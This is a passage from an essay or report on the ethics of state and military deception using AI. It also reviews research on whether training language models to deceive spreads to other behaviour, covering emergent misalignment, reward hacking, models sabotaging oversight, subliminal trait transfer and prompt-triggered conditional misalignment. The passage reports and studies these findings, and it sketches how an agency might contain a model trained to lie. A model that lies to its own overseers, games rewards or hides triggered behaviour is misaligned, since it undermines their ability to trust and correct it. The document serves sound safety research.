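Rivals' activity also strengthens the case for making realistic deceptions to test defences. This justifies producing deceptive material for people who have agreed to see it, but not trying it out on strangers.

### What civilians are owed

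Kant took the strictest view of lying, arguing in a 1797 essay that no one may lie even to a murderer who asks where his intended victim is hiding. Few people accept this view, which would rule out a false radio call and every other deception the military wants to use.

On a more moderate view, war can suspend the duty not to lie to soldiers, but not the same duty towards civilians. Lying steers people's choices by a method they have not accepted. Soldiers know that the enemy will try to mislead them and have taken up arms against it, but neither is true of civilians.

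Bok's test of publicity gives the same result. She asks whether a liar could openly defend the practice to reasonable people, including those it would deceive. Armies can publicly defend deceiving enemy commanders, and they publish manuals on how to do it. The Pentagon could not have announced to Filipinos that it meant to frighten them away from their main vaccine during a pandemic.

Nearly every large deception reaches civilians too, so a rule against misleading any of them would forbid even dummy tanks beside a road. Walzer's work on civilian casualties suggests a way to avoid this problem. The older doctrine of double effect excuses harm to civilians that an attacker foresees but does not intend. Walzer's principle of double intention also requires the attacker to try to reduce that harm. *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, by Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, builds this principle into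 the design of an armed robot.

If this applied to lies as well as weapons, it would allow the fake call at Pokrovsk even if a villager with a receiver heard it. But a planner who could reach a militant recruiter by private message would have to do that instead of posting to a forum of several thousand people. If no narrower channel existed, the planner would have to weigh the value of deceiving the recruiter against the number of other people who would also be deceived.

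### Trust in official statements

A government's honest statements are useful only if people believe them. When people discover that an official body has deceived them, they become less willing to believe that body and others like it. AI lets a government run more deceptions, so there are more for the public to discover. Some of the resulting distrust falls on health ministries and embassies that had no say in the decision to deceive.

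The Soufan Center (2026), a security research organisation, warns that large amounts of AI-generated material may leave people unwilling to believe any source, and that various adversaries want this. If so, a democracy that adds to the confusion helps those adversaries.

One reply is that the damage will happen anyway, because criminals and hostile states will keep producing fakes whatever democracies decide. Another is that a decoy transmitter's signals are not sent in a government's name, so its discovery doesn't discredit anyone's public statements. The second reply seems right about transmitters, but neither is a strong defence of inventing citizens, because exposure damages trust in the makers in particular. Genuine polio workers faced the backlash after the CIA's fake vaccination drive in Pakistan.

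Using fake personas also has a strategic drawback. Exposing a rival's deception campaign works only if people believe the government that exposes it, and they will be less likely to believe a government that runs fake personas of its own.

### When commanders cannot tell which signals are real

In August 2026 Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, told a meeting in Honolulu that simple AI tools were undermining leaders' confidence in digital information. He said this doubt would affect more than individual operations and could weaken the country's ability to "generate that unity of effort" it needs to deter or defend against an attack.

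Bradley's own staff had been playing tricks on him with AI, and he thought people outside the inner circle probably couldn't have told the difference. The headline of Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* went further than his reported remarks, which were about a weaker ability to deter or defend.

The argument from his warning to a larger war needs further premises. Commanders decide how to respond to a threat partly from signals they cannot check in person. If convincing fakes become common, commanders will sometimes act on a false alarm and sometimes dismiss a real one. In a crisis between states not yet fighting, either mistake could start or widen a war.

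Automation may spread false signals faster. An intelligence official told Defense One that operators now see a picture that draws on dozens or even thousands of data sources and updates every 15 minutes. A false signal that enters such a system could reach many people before an analyst questions it. Bradley said the government was working to protect its data from attacks by AI agents.

He was warning about hostile actors, and his own command wants AI for influence operations, so he evidently doesn't think the danger rules out American use. A defender of deception could add that confusion is often the goal. Once a war has begun, an enemy commander who distrusts his screens may hesitate and lose ground without anyone escalating.

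That answer works well for a battle but much less well for a crisis. Egypt benefited in 1973 because its repeated mobilisations had led Israel to discount the warnings. Two nuclear-armed states would both lose if one learned to ignore real alerts or mistook a decoy movement for the start of an attack. The argument is therefore strong against deceiving early-warning systems and the leaders who rely on them, but weak against using a false convoy during a campaign.

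### Ceasefires and arms control

In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant also prohibited methods of fighting that would destroy the trust needed for a lasting peace. These included using poisoners and assassins and spreading false reports.

His concern applies to AI. Wars usually end with messages that each side has to believe, such as an order to stop firing at noon. Models can now forge the voices and faces of the people who give such orders. After one false surrender of the kind Jensen and Crockett imagined, soldiers might ignore a real one and keep shooting.

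The German surrender in May 1945 is a strong counterexample. German envoys signed it at the same Allied headquarters that had directed Fortitude, despite the earlier deception. Enemies who negotiate seldom rely on each other's honesty. They send envoys in person, and they write inspections into arms-control treaties because they expect cheating.

The reply works only while those checks remain reliable. Forged satellite images or inspection records would undermine the evidence that allows states to make agreements without trusting each other. A blanket ban on battlefield deception would do little to protect this evidence, since most ruses don't involve it. States would do better to ban deception in ceasefire messages, crisis hotlines and treaty monitoring, even where no existing law clearly does so.

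### Whether a machine deceiver is morally different

Most of these arguments also apply to human deceivers. If AI changes the moral position, it is probably because AI can deceive on a larger scale, has no conscience, and makes it harder to say who is responsible.

Scale matters because the harm to trust and to bystanders grows with the number of deceptions. A human agent has to choose whom to spend time on, which gives strangers some unintended protection. Still, OpenAI found that the October campaigns closely resembled complex operations from before AI. The most successful one depended on recruited staff and planted stories, so for now, scale is more a reason for caution than a proven difference between AI and human deception.

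A person ordered to deceive can refuse, which is a real safeguard but easy to overrate. Senior American diplomats objected to the Pentagon's Philippines campaign, but it went ahead with soldiers and contractors who were willing to write the posts. Employees of the Russian research centre couldn't refuse to take part in the deception, because their employer had deceived them too. Developers have trained some commercial models to refuse instructions to lie, but a military customer can ask for a version that complies.

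Arkin and colleagues tried to build a substitute for refusal, an "ethical governor" placed between an armed robot's decisions and its weapons. The governor first checks a proposed attack against prohibitions from the law of war, then determines whether the rules of engagement require an attack. Next it searches for the combination of weapon, aim and firing position that limits harm to civilians. If the attack fails any check, the governor blocks it. It can also alert the operator to a possible violation.

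A governor for lies would be harder to write than one for weapons. One of the robot's rules forbids attacks near a cultural landmark, which a machine can check against a map, but it has no similar way to check who will read a false message or what they will do once they believe it. Even for weapons, the design assumed that a robot could reliably identify its targets, which Arkin and colleagues admitted the technology of the time could not do in most situations.

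The governor's rule on responsibility does carry over to deceptive systems. The governor evaluates an attack only while someone has assumed responsibility for it. A deceptive system could likewise require a named officer who answers for all the model's output within the approved purpose, including lies that nobody foresaw. Otherwise the commander can blame the model, its developer can blame the commander's instructions, and there may be a contractor between them. The Iranian campaign looked like the work of a commercial firm, but OpenAI could not identify who had commissioned it.

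Survey evidence suggests that people look for a human to blame when a robot deceives. *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, a 2024 survey of 498 people by Andres Rosero and colleagues, found that respondents tended to blame the robot's developers or owners for deceptions they considered unacceptable. They objected most to a cleaning robot that concealed its camera and least to a care robot that lied to spare a patient's feelings.

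People may accept deception more readily when it serves them. *The Effects of Experience on Deception in Human-Agent Negotiation* (Johnathan Mell and colleagues, 2020) reports three studies in which people's approval of deceptive tactics depended on their past experience of negotiating. A bad experience with a software opponent could raise that approval. Officers who have just been deceived may be poor judges of how much deception to authorise in return. However, none of the studies was about war, and people's approval of a tactic is weak evidence that it is right.

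### Verdicts by target

The case for permitting deceptive AI is strongest when its target is an enemy machine. Software has no judgment of its own to disrespect, so whether deceiving it is acceptable depends almost entirely on the consequences. Fooling a program that maps a base from phone signals protects the people on the base and misleads few others. But people who never saw the false signal could die if the target is a system that warns of nuclear attack or helps an enemy avoid hitting civilians. A state should not deceive those systems, even when it could do so easily.

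Deceiving enemy soldiers with AI is also permissible in an armed conflict, for the same reasons that a human officer may deceive them. The most important limits are that a person is responsible for each operation and that no operation imitates the messages used to end fighting. In peacetime, war no longer justifies the deception, so an agency that wants to deceive a foreign officer has to justify it by its particular purpose, as it would if it used a human spy.

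The case for deception is weakest when the targets are foreign publics. They still have a claim to the truth, and deception that is discovered damages the institutions that most need their trust. The benefits are also uncertain, even for rivals who use it with little restraint. A government can instead answer a hostile campaign under its own name or expose the people running it. A general permission to use AI personas against civilian populations would need much better evidence than its supporters have offered.

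Whether it is acceptable to deceive **test subjects** depends mostly on consent. In later research with Jaeeun Shim, Arkin distinguished deception that benefits the deceiver from deception that benefits the deceived, and a phishing exercise can be largely the second kind. But a bank that hires a red team has consented on behalf of staff who may know nothing about it. Telling staff in advance that tests will happen, and telling each person afterwards what was false, answers most of this objection without revealing the date.

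## Whether training a model to deceive changes its other behaviour

Training a model to deceive an enemy officer may also make it less honest with an agency's own staff, so the training may be unwise even when the agency has good reason to deceive the officer.

Most experiments on how narrow training changes a model's other behaviour used bad code or bad advice, and very few used authorised deception. Their results apply to authorised deception mainly by analogy, some more closely than others.

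### Insecure code and unrelated harm

In the best-known study, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help, each paired with a reply that contained only code with a security flaw. The requests did not mention security and the replies did not disclose the flaw, so a real user would have received insecure code without warning. GPT-4o rarely wrote insecure code before this training, but afterwards it did so more than 80% of the time on new requests.

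The researchers then asked the model eight open-ended questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. They used GPT-4o to score each answer for harm from 0 to 100, and excluded incoherent answers. The original model never gave misaligned answers, but the fine-tuned model did about 20% of the time. It told a bored user to look for expired medicines that might make them feel woozy, and suggested that a user who was fed up with their husband hire a hitman. Betley and colleagues named the effect emergent misalignment.

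The rate varies a great deal with the model and the questions. Weaker models hardly showed the effect, while GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model, gave misaligned answers about half the time. One of the journal's referees pointed out in the published *Peer Review File* that on 48 further questions every model except GPT-4o had a rate of around 3% or less. Betley and colleagues replied that GPT-4.1 did much worse than GPT-4o on those questions.

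The model trained on insecure code usually went on refusing harmful requests, yet it gave harmful answers to innocent ones. Betley and colleagues also trained a model to stop refusing harmful requests, and it complied with them but did not volunteer harm in the same way. The insecure-code training therefore did more than remove the model's safeguards.

The model was also more willing to deceive. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) describes in detail the 20 factual questions included in the original tests. The model answers them under five system prompts: one is neutral, one forbids lying, one permits it, one rewards it and one penalises it. Betley and colleagues told a referee that they saw no important difference between the prompts that awarded points and those that took them away. An agency needs a model that closely follows orders about when to lie,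 which this one did not do, although nobody had trained it to.

### When the user asks for the flaw

Betley and colleagues repeated the training with the same insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code and gave a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. The resulting model did not show similar misalignment.

The results suggested that how far a trained behaviour affects a model's other behaviour depends partly on the apparent intention behind it. Someone who slips a flaw into a stranger's program seems malicious, while a teacher who writes the same flaw for a class does not. This was encouraging for sanctioned deception, because an agency might be able to keep a harmful-looking skill from affecting the model's other behaviour by stating the legitimate purpose in every training example.

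A referee offered the less hopeful reading that the model may have responded to strong benign cues in the altered requests without registering anything like intent. Betley and colleagues answered with evidence from other experiments rather than a new test of this one.

Both readings predict the same answers to the standard questions, but they differ on whether an agency could rely on the protection in new settings. The protection should hold if the model has learned something about purpose, but it could fail when the wording changes if the model has only linked the flaws to certain wording. Researchers have since re-tested the control for conditional misalignment, which appears only when a prompt resembles the training data.

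The control also involves no deception, because the person who asks for the insecure code receives it and knows it is insecure. In a sanctioned operation, the agency asks for the lie and somebody else believes it. Betley and colleagues therefore tested training on a potentially harmful skill that the user had approved, but not training to deceive a third party at the user's request.

### Lying under pressure

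Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured dishonesty more directly in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*. Working mainly with two small open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, they fine-tuned some copies on insecure code, wrong mathematics or wrong medical advice, and others on correct versions of the same material.

They used two tests, MASK and DeceptionBench. MASK asks a neutral question to establish what the model treats as true, then puts it in a situation where the truth is inconvenient. In one example, an investigation has found harmful substances in a product, and the model has to tell customers about it. The honesty score falls when the model contradicts its earlier answer. DeceptionBench counts a response as deceptive if the model's written reasoning is right but its final answer contradicts that reasoning.

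The table shows some of the largest falls on MASK, all for Llama.

| Subject of the training data | Type of MASK question | Honesty score after correct data | Honesty score after bad data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Providing facts | 56.9 | 34.3 |
| Medicine | Providing facts | 55.1 | 38.0 |
| Code | Disinformation | 71.2 | 36.8 |

The results were mixed. Training on wrong mathematics did not reduce honesty on the disinformation questions. On DeceptionBench, training on badly wrong medical advice produced a deception rate of 34.5%, compared with 22.2% after correct advice and 26.9% with no extra training. Training on severely insecure code left the rate almost unchanged, at 26.8%.

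Hu and colleagues also mixed a little bad medical advice into ordinary training data, as might happen by accident. With 1% bad data (roughly 100 examples added to 10,000), Qwen's honesty score on MASK fell by 25% relative to the original model, while Llama's fell by only 8%. Models trained on 5% to 20% bad data showed no systematic decline in tests of general knowledge, mathematics and programming, so a developer who relied on such tests could easily miss the change in honesty.

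Results on DeceptionBench were less consistent across these mixtures. Qwen's rate rose from 18.9% with ordinary data alone to 22.8% with 2% bad data and 26.3% with 20%. Llama's rate was 25.7% with no bad data, 21.1% with 5%, 30.6% with 30% and 26.7% with 50%.

In another experiment, the bad examples came from conversations in which Llama played a therapist and a second model played its clients. Some clients wanted real help, while "biased" ones wanted approval for something harmful, such as going back to heavy drinking. The clients rated the replies, and Hu and colleagues trained Llama on the 10,000 highest-rated conversations.

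| Share of biased clients | Deception rate after training |
|---|---|
| None | 27.9% |
| 10% | 30.5% |
| 20% | 28.8% |
| 50% | 33.5% |
| 100% | 36.5% |

Hu and colleagues seem to put too much weight on their finding that the model became more deceptive with 10% biased clients. The published percentages fit a test of about 180 questions, so the rise in the deception rate from 27.9% to 30.5% amounts to about four answers, and the rate dropped again at 20%. The larger rises at 50% and 100% are better evidence. On MASK, the honesty score for providing facts fell from 47.8 to 44.9 with only 5% biased clients.

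Both models were small, real clients might behave differently, and nobody had ordered the lies. The therapist experiment is still a useful warning for a developer who wants a deceptive model to learn from its targets' reactions, because such a model would also improve by saying whatever people accept.

### A change of character

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked inside GPT-4o to find out why training a model to write bad code can lead it to recommend a hitman. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into separate features, many of which match a recognisable theme. They compared about 2.1 million features before and after training on bad code or bad advice to find those that had become more active.

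The feature that stood out responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. When they artificially strengthened it in the original GPT-4o, the model gave misaligned answers. When they weakened it in models that were already misaligned, such answers became less common. Several other influential features related to sarcasm and satirical bad advice.

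One explanation starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. To predict what people say, it has to represent many kinds of character, including nasty ones. Later training on bad answers strengthens a character who gives such answers, rather than teaching the model each one separately. This makes all of them more likely at once, and the character then turns up in other conversations. Some models referred to a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning.

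*"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* offers some indirect support. This 2026 study fine-tuned models to show narcissistic, psychopathic or Machiavellian traits, then gave them a separate task in which they could lie. The fine-tuned models told an average of 1.44 deceptive lies, against 1.03 for the original models. The narcissistic models lied most, at 1.62, although manipulation is more closely associated with Machiavellianism.

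Reinforcement learning can also produce the effect. Wang and colleagues rewarded versions of OpenAI's o3-mini for inaccurate answers, and many became broadly misaligned. The effect was much stronger in a version OpenAI had built without safety training. That should worry military customers, who may want such a version because ordinary models refuse to lie.

Pretraining text also contains spies who lie to the enemy but report faithfully to their own side. Under the persona explanation, a model might take on a more suitable character if its training examples resembled these spies more than villains. Wang and colleagues did not test this.

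The misalignment was easy to reverse, at least on the study's tests. After GPT-4o had been trained on insecure code, further training on about 120 examples of secure code reduced its misaligned answers to 0.1%. Using a similar amount of correct health advice instead reduced them to 0.5%. On a broader set of questions, some of the bad behaviour remained above its original level.

The model trained on health advice also remained more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code. An agency might therefore be able to train a model to deceive, then use honest examples from other subjects to limit the side effects without removing the skill. The result could also mean that the underlying change remains but the standard questions don't detect it.

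Misalignment spreads more readily to some tasks than to others. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, combined three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising). They made a model misaligned on one combination and tested it on all twelve. Misalignment spread more readily to the same task in a new subject than to a new task in the same subject. It also spread strongly between advice and tutoring, perhaps because both involve telling someone what to do.

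If deception spreads in the same way, a model that has learned to mislead enemy officers in conversation would be more likely to mislead the agency's own staff in conversation than when summarising a document. Advisory work might therefore be the first use the agency would want to restrict.

### Cheating on tests

A model in reinforcement learning sometimes earns the reward without doing the task, for example by writing code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem. This is called reward hacking. It may resemble sanctioned deception more closely than writing insecure code does, because the model succeeds by getting a judge to accept something false.

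Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real coding problems. It gave no misaligned answers on their main test, but on other tests it was more deceptive, made things up more often and was more inclined to sabotage human oversight. The toxic-persona feature also became more active.

A model can thus become less honest without expressing openly malicious aims. A developer who trained a model to deceive in negotiations, then tested it only with questions about ruling the world, could miss the most important change, the drop in honesty.

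Monte MacDiarmid and others studied reward hacking in training that resembled a company's own. According to Askin and colleagues, MacDiarmid's group found that filtering out the episodes of cheating did not remove the resulting misalignment. If the same is true of deception, an agency could not make a deceptive model's output safe for further training just by deleting the lies.

### Traits that pass through training data

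Developers often train one model on text that another has written, a practice called distillation. In 2025, Alex Cloud and others reported that distillation can pass on traits that nobody can see in the text, an effect they called subliminal learning.

In the basic experiment, researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves owls, then ask it to continue lists of numbers. They throw away any reply that contains anything other than numbers and train a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on the rest. The student then names owls as its favourite animal more often than it did before training.

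*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) repeated the experiment and extended it to actors and politicians. In one case, a Qwen student trained on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for Trump named Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for a student trained on ordinary numbers. A simple statistical classifier could barely distinguish the two sets of numbers.

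The effect was uneven, though. Qwen student models became less likely to name elephants, dogs or tigers after training on numbers from teacher models that favoured those animals. Chess moves transmitted traits less strongly than numbers did. Ministral-8B showed almost no effect, which suggests that some models may be naturally resistant.

Misalignment can pass from a teacher model to a student model, just as a harmless trait like a fondness for owls can. Askin and colleagues trained teachers on harmful answers and found that students became misaligned even though they saw only harmless prompts. This happened even when the students wrote all the text themselves and the teacher only supplied a probability for each word. Changing the prompts affected how much misalignment the student acquired, but the teacher largely determined which tasks the misalignment affected.

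An agency might create a similar risk without noticing. For example, it might train a model to deceive, then use that model to write practice dialogues for training a translation system. Staff could check every dialogue and find nothing wrong. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) found that even faithful paraphrases of existing text could pass on a teacher model's preference for an animal, raising the student model's preference by up to 19 percentage points. The preference was passed on even when the text expressed dislike of the animal.

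*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) warns that neither filtering the data nor testing behaviour can detect this channel, so it looks for a pattern in the weights instead. A given teacher's trait pushes the weights in nearly the same direction whatever the training data contains, so a defender can look for it by comparing the weight changes from several data sets.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) seriously challenge these findings in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They found that the effect appeared only with some settings of LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, and disappeared when they trained all of a model's weights.

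The effect also depended heavily on the system prompt. In one test, a student model was trained on numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured wolves, under a system prompt that identified the student as ChatGPT. When asked about its favourite animal under the same prompt, the student mentioned wolves in 98% of its answers, compared with 0.9% under Qwen's usual prompt.

That is partly good news, since a trait tied to one prompt will not appear everywhere. But an inspector who tests the student under a different prompt may miss it. Even if the effect is an artefact of LoRA, it still matters, because LoRA is cheap and a contractor may well use it. Askin and colleagues used LoRA in their natural-language experiments, so it isn't clear that their students would have become misaligned without it.

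A reasonable precaution is to avoid using a deceptive model's output to train anything built on the same original model. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that researchers see the transfer most consistently between models with the same origin. The precaution may still fail, because recent work has found transfer between different models when the questions cover a broad range of subjects.

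Deceptive text could also reach models that the agency has never handled. If an invented persona posts on a public forum, developers may later collect its posts as training data. In the closest experiment, reported in *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained language models from scratch, with invented documents about AI systems that behave badly making up about 1% of the training text.

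The model trained on extra documents about badly behaved AI chose the bad option in 51% of test scenarios, against 45% for a model trained without them. Both chose it in 40% of scenarios the documents did not cover. After the usual later training to make models helpful and safe, the first model did slightly better than the second, though some other ways of adding such documents had lasting effects. Documents about well-behaved AI had a much larger effect, cutting the rate from 45% to 9%.

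These results suggest that a modest amount of text about deceptive AI is unlikely to ruin a later model. But the documents openly described AI systems making bad choices, whereas a fake persona's posts look like an ordinary person wrote them. A later model might therefore learn the posts' false claims without learning anything about how an AI behaves. Tice and colleagues did not test such posts, and their models were small.

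### Reasons for doubt

The basic finding of emergent misalignment has been replicated in many models and with many kinds of bad advice, but the reliability of the measurements is less settled.

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At first the model seemed to recover after only 40 safe examples and to resist the second round of bad training. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and they could make the model misaligned again. This does not refute the quick reversal that Wang and colleagues found with different data and a different model, but it is a good reason not to rely on a hundred honest examples as a cure.

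Harmless training data can also produce bad answers. *Position* (2026), a critique of research that describes misalignment in human terms, reports that after a model was fine-tuned on unusual aesthetic preferences, 54 of its 918 coherent answers (5.9%) met the usual definition of emergent misalignment. The rate was 4.5% for scatological preferences and 4.0% in an earlier experiment with deliberately bad code.

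If training a model on odd tastes does as much damage as training it on malicious code, apparent intent cannot be the whole explanation. Any unusual training may disturb a model's normal character, or the test may also pick up answers that are merely strange. If the first explanation is right, an agency would get less protection from a lawful purpose than the educational control suggested.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that a single misalignment rate depends on the judge, the cut-off score and the questions, and recommends measuring separate behaviours instead. It also warns that a model may give a wrong answer because training damaged its knowledge, not because it is dishonest. An agency whose model gave a false briefing would have the same difficulty telling which of these was the cause.

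The source of the training data may also matter. Most of these experiments used examples written by a language model. When Wang and colleagues used data from people, they found broad misalignment only in models that had become slightly incoherent or were slightly misaligned to begin with. Training on records of real deception operations might therefore have weaker side effects than training on invented ones.

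### Deception that somebody approved

An experiment on sanctioned deception needs both an order to deceive and a target who does not know about it. Most of the main experiments have only one of these, or neither.

| Experiment | Did someone ask for the behaviour? | Did the training data mislead anyone? |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code (Betley and colleagues) | No | Yes, a user who expected sound code |
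| Insecure code on request (Betley and colleagues) | Yes, for a legitimate purpose | No |
| Wrong code, mathematics and medical advice (Hu and colleagues) | No | Yes, users who expected correct answers |
| Cheating on coding problems (Wang and colleagues) | No | Yes, the system that scored the work |

The closest exception is *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives*, in which rewarding a small model for lying to customers made its lies more successful but not more frequent. But the model lied for a company's profit, and the researchers tested it on more customer service without checking whether it would also lie to the company.

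A direct test would train two copies of a model on the same lies to an enemy officer, but include a lawful order to deceive him in only one copy's examples. Researchers would then ask each copy to report to the person giving the orders, including when the truth was unwelcome. If only the copy trained without the order became dishonest in its reports, that would be good evidence that such orders limit how far deception spreads to other behaviour.

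The test would also need a copy with no extra training, because ordinary models already deceive in some situations. In *Four Bridges* (2026), a game in which one player has information that the others lack, leading models behaved deceptively 73% of the time on average, with individual models ranging from 6% to 100%. Without that copy, an agency could blame its training for dishonesty the model already had, or mistake new dishonesty for the model's usual behaviour.

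## Keeping trained deception inside its authorised context

An agency that trains a model to deceive will want it to do so only in authorised operations. Developers can try to achieve this by rewording the training examples, adding a penalty to the training, or keeping the deception in a separate set of weights. All the methods researchers have tested reduced deception outside the authorised context, but how much remained depended heavily on which prompts they tried.

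### Asking for the lie during training

The cheapest method is inoculation prompting, which two groups of researchers developed at about the same time. The version in Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), *Inoculation Prompting*, has four steps:

1. Collect training examples that include a behaviour the model should not show in general.
2. Add an instruction to each example that asks for the behaviour, and leave the replies as they are.
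3. Fine-tune the model on the altered examples.
4. Remove the instruction before using the model.

In the simplest demonstration, GPT-4.1 was trained to answer maths questions in Spanish and in capital letters, and it learned both habits. But when the system prompt during training was "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered new questions in English, often still in capitals.

Asking for a behaviour in the training prompt can stop a model from picking it up, probably because training changes the weights most when the model gave the reply a low probability. Under an ordinary prompt, a Spanish reply is unlikely, and training can make it more likely by inclining the model towards Spanish everywhere. If the prompt already asks for Spanish, the reply is likely anyway, so there is less pressure to change the model's general behaviour.

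Stating permission to deceive should work the same way. A helpful assistant is unlikely to lie to an officer who asks it a question, and training on such lies could make the model less honest in general. If every training dialogue begins with a lawful order to deceive the officer, the order already explains the lie. Tan and colleagues think this is why Betley and colleagues' experiment produced no emergent misalignment when the user asked for insecure code for a class.

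The training prompt has to describe the behaviour it is meant to contain. A prompt saying that the model's code often contains subtle errors reduced emergent misalignment, but a similar prompt that mentioned only writing code did not. The prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" also nearly eliminated the broad misalignment, but the models still wrote insecure code when the prompt was absent, perhaps because it described malice and not bad code. If an agency's training prompt described the mission but never mentioned lying, the resulting model might have no malice but still lie to everyone.

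*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025), a separate paper with the same main title, suggests choosing the instruction by testing how strongly each candidate brings out the behaviour before training. In four of five comparisons, the strength of this effect predicted the instruction's effectiveness fairly well, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. In the fifth, the model had no training in following instructions, so none of the candidates brought out the behaviour. Small changes of wording could also matter. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced a model's flattery of its users much more than "Respond as if the above solution is correct" did.

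The method also requires the developer to know in advance which behaviour to name. That is easy for the lying itself but harder for side effects nobody has thought of. In two of six models, inoculation made the model more likely to misbehave when told to. An agency might welcome this, since it wants a model that lies on command, but one of those models also became more willing to follow other harmful instructions.

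In the reward-hacking study by Monte MacDiarmid's group, inoculation prompting cut emergent misalignment by 75% to 90%, and Anthropic has started using the technique to train its Claude models. But Anthropic never wants the bad behaviour, so it can permanently drop the instruction permitting it after training, whereas an agency would bring its instruction back for every operation.

### Prompts that bring the behaviour back

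Tan and colleagues noticed that a model trained on insecure code under an inoculation prompt could still give misaligned answers when its system prompt was "You write secure code", and they could not explain why.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues investigated this more fully in *Conditional misalignment* (2026), starting by re-testing the insecure code that users had requested for a legitimate purpose. They trained GPT-4.1 on the same data and, as before, found almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. They then added text to each question saying that the user was preparing materials for a class and wanted an answer "for legitimate purposes only". With this wording, the model gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time on average, and much more often on some questions. A model trained on secure code gave almost none with the same wording.

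GPT-4o barely showed the effect, at 0.3%, so the effect does not appear in every model. Where it appears, it suggests that the model linked bad behaviour to wording that grants permission, without learning what the permission covered. The classroom wording even included a statement that the answer would not intentionally contain errors.

A unit that runs deceptions will mention targets, lawful purposes and authorisation in its legal reviews and reports to the commander, just as it does in its orders to deceive. If those words become the model's cue to lie, the model may be least reliable with the people who supervise it.

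An instruction to be honest may not help either. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code under the "malicious, evil" prompt, and it later gave misaligned answers when told it was "a maximally truth-seeking AI". In another experiment, they trained the model on answers that fitted Adolf Hitler's biography, under the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". It rarely claimed to be Hitler without a prompt, but nearly always did with the training prompt. Some copies also did when told never to adopt an unexpected character. Results varied widely between training runs, and with a different inoculation prompt, only close paraphrases of it had this effect.

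Mixing in harmless data has a similar weakness. When GPT-4o was trained on a mix of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversation, fewer than 0.4% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned. The figure rose to 22.3% when the system prompt instructed the model to format its answers as Python code. If an agency diluted its deceptive dialogues with honest ones, its model could pass the usual tests and still give misaligned answers to prompts that resemble the deceptive dialogues.

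*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tried to avoid accidental cues by tying the behaviour to an invented token, but other prompts still triggered it. All the related cues it tested raised misalignment, and in many cases English synonyms for the token, or a prompt that negated it, also brought out the behaviour. The strength of the effect varied widely between training runs.

Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, looked for a way to predict which prompts are dangerous. They trained small Qwen models on bad advice about medicine, finance, law, security and extreme sports, all under the "malicious, evil" prompt. The 7-billion-parameter models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time without a system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the training prompt. Some of the misalignment under the training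 prompt is probably obedience, because the models were asked to be malicious, but less direct prompts about risky advice or unusual tips also raised the rate.

Kwon and colleagues recorded the model's internal activity just before it began each answer and compared it with the model's activity during training. When the match was closer, the prompt tended to produce misaligned answers more often. The rank correlation was 0.89 for the smaller model and 0.77 for a larger one, compared with 0.67 and 0.51 for a measure based only on the prompts' wording. An agency could use such readings to screen the prompts its staff use. This screening would miss dangerous prompts that nobody had thought to test, and the study covered only two behaviours in one family of models.

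### A model ordered to lie about trivia

The closest test of authorised lying so far is Dubiński and colleagues' "Obvious Lies" experiment. The system prompt tells the model to give obviously incorrect answers to trivia questions and to handle everything else "truthfully and helpfully". They used this prompt to collect false answers to 6,000 questions, for example that Mars is the eleventh planet from the Sun or that the Korean War began in 1776. They discarded any answer that was correct or hinted that it was false, then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the rest under the same prompt.

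It resembles a sanctioned operation in that an operator orders the lies, limits them to one subject, and in the same order requires honesty about everything else. The person asking the question also has not requested a bad answer and gets no warning of one, unlike the user in the insecure-code control.

Dubiński and colleagues then asked the model the standard open-ended questions, rather than trivia, with the order still in the prompt. A copy trained on GPT-4.1's own lies gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time, and a copy trained on another model's lies did so 21.6% of the time. Before the training, GPT-4.1 gave almost none under this prompt.

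The copy trained on its own lies gave no misaligned answers when the researchers replaced the order with a similar harmless prompt, or with one telling it to answer trivia questions correctly. So the bad behaviour stayed within the authorised context fairly well, but inside that context the model went beyond what the order allowed. A fake supply clerk with the same fault might keep to the cover story about tank movements and then give a sick soldier dangerous medical advice that no officer had approved.

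The experiment differs from a real operation in some important ways. The lies were meant to be obvious, but an agency needs convincing ones. The researchers also counted harmful answers of all kinds and did not ask the model to report to the person who had ordered the lies.

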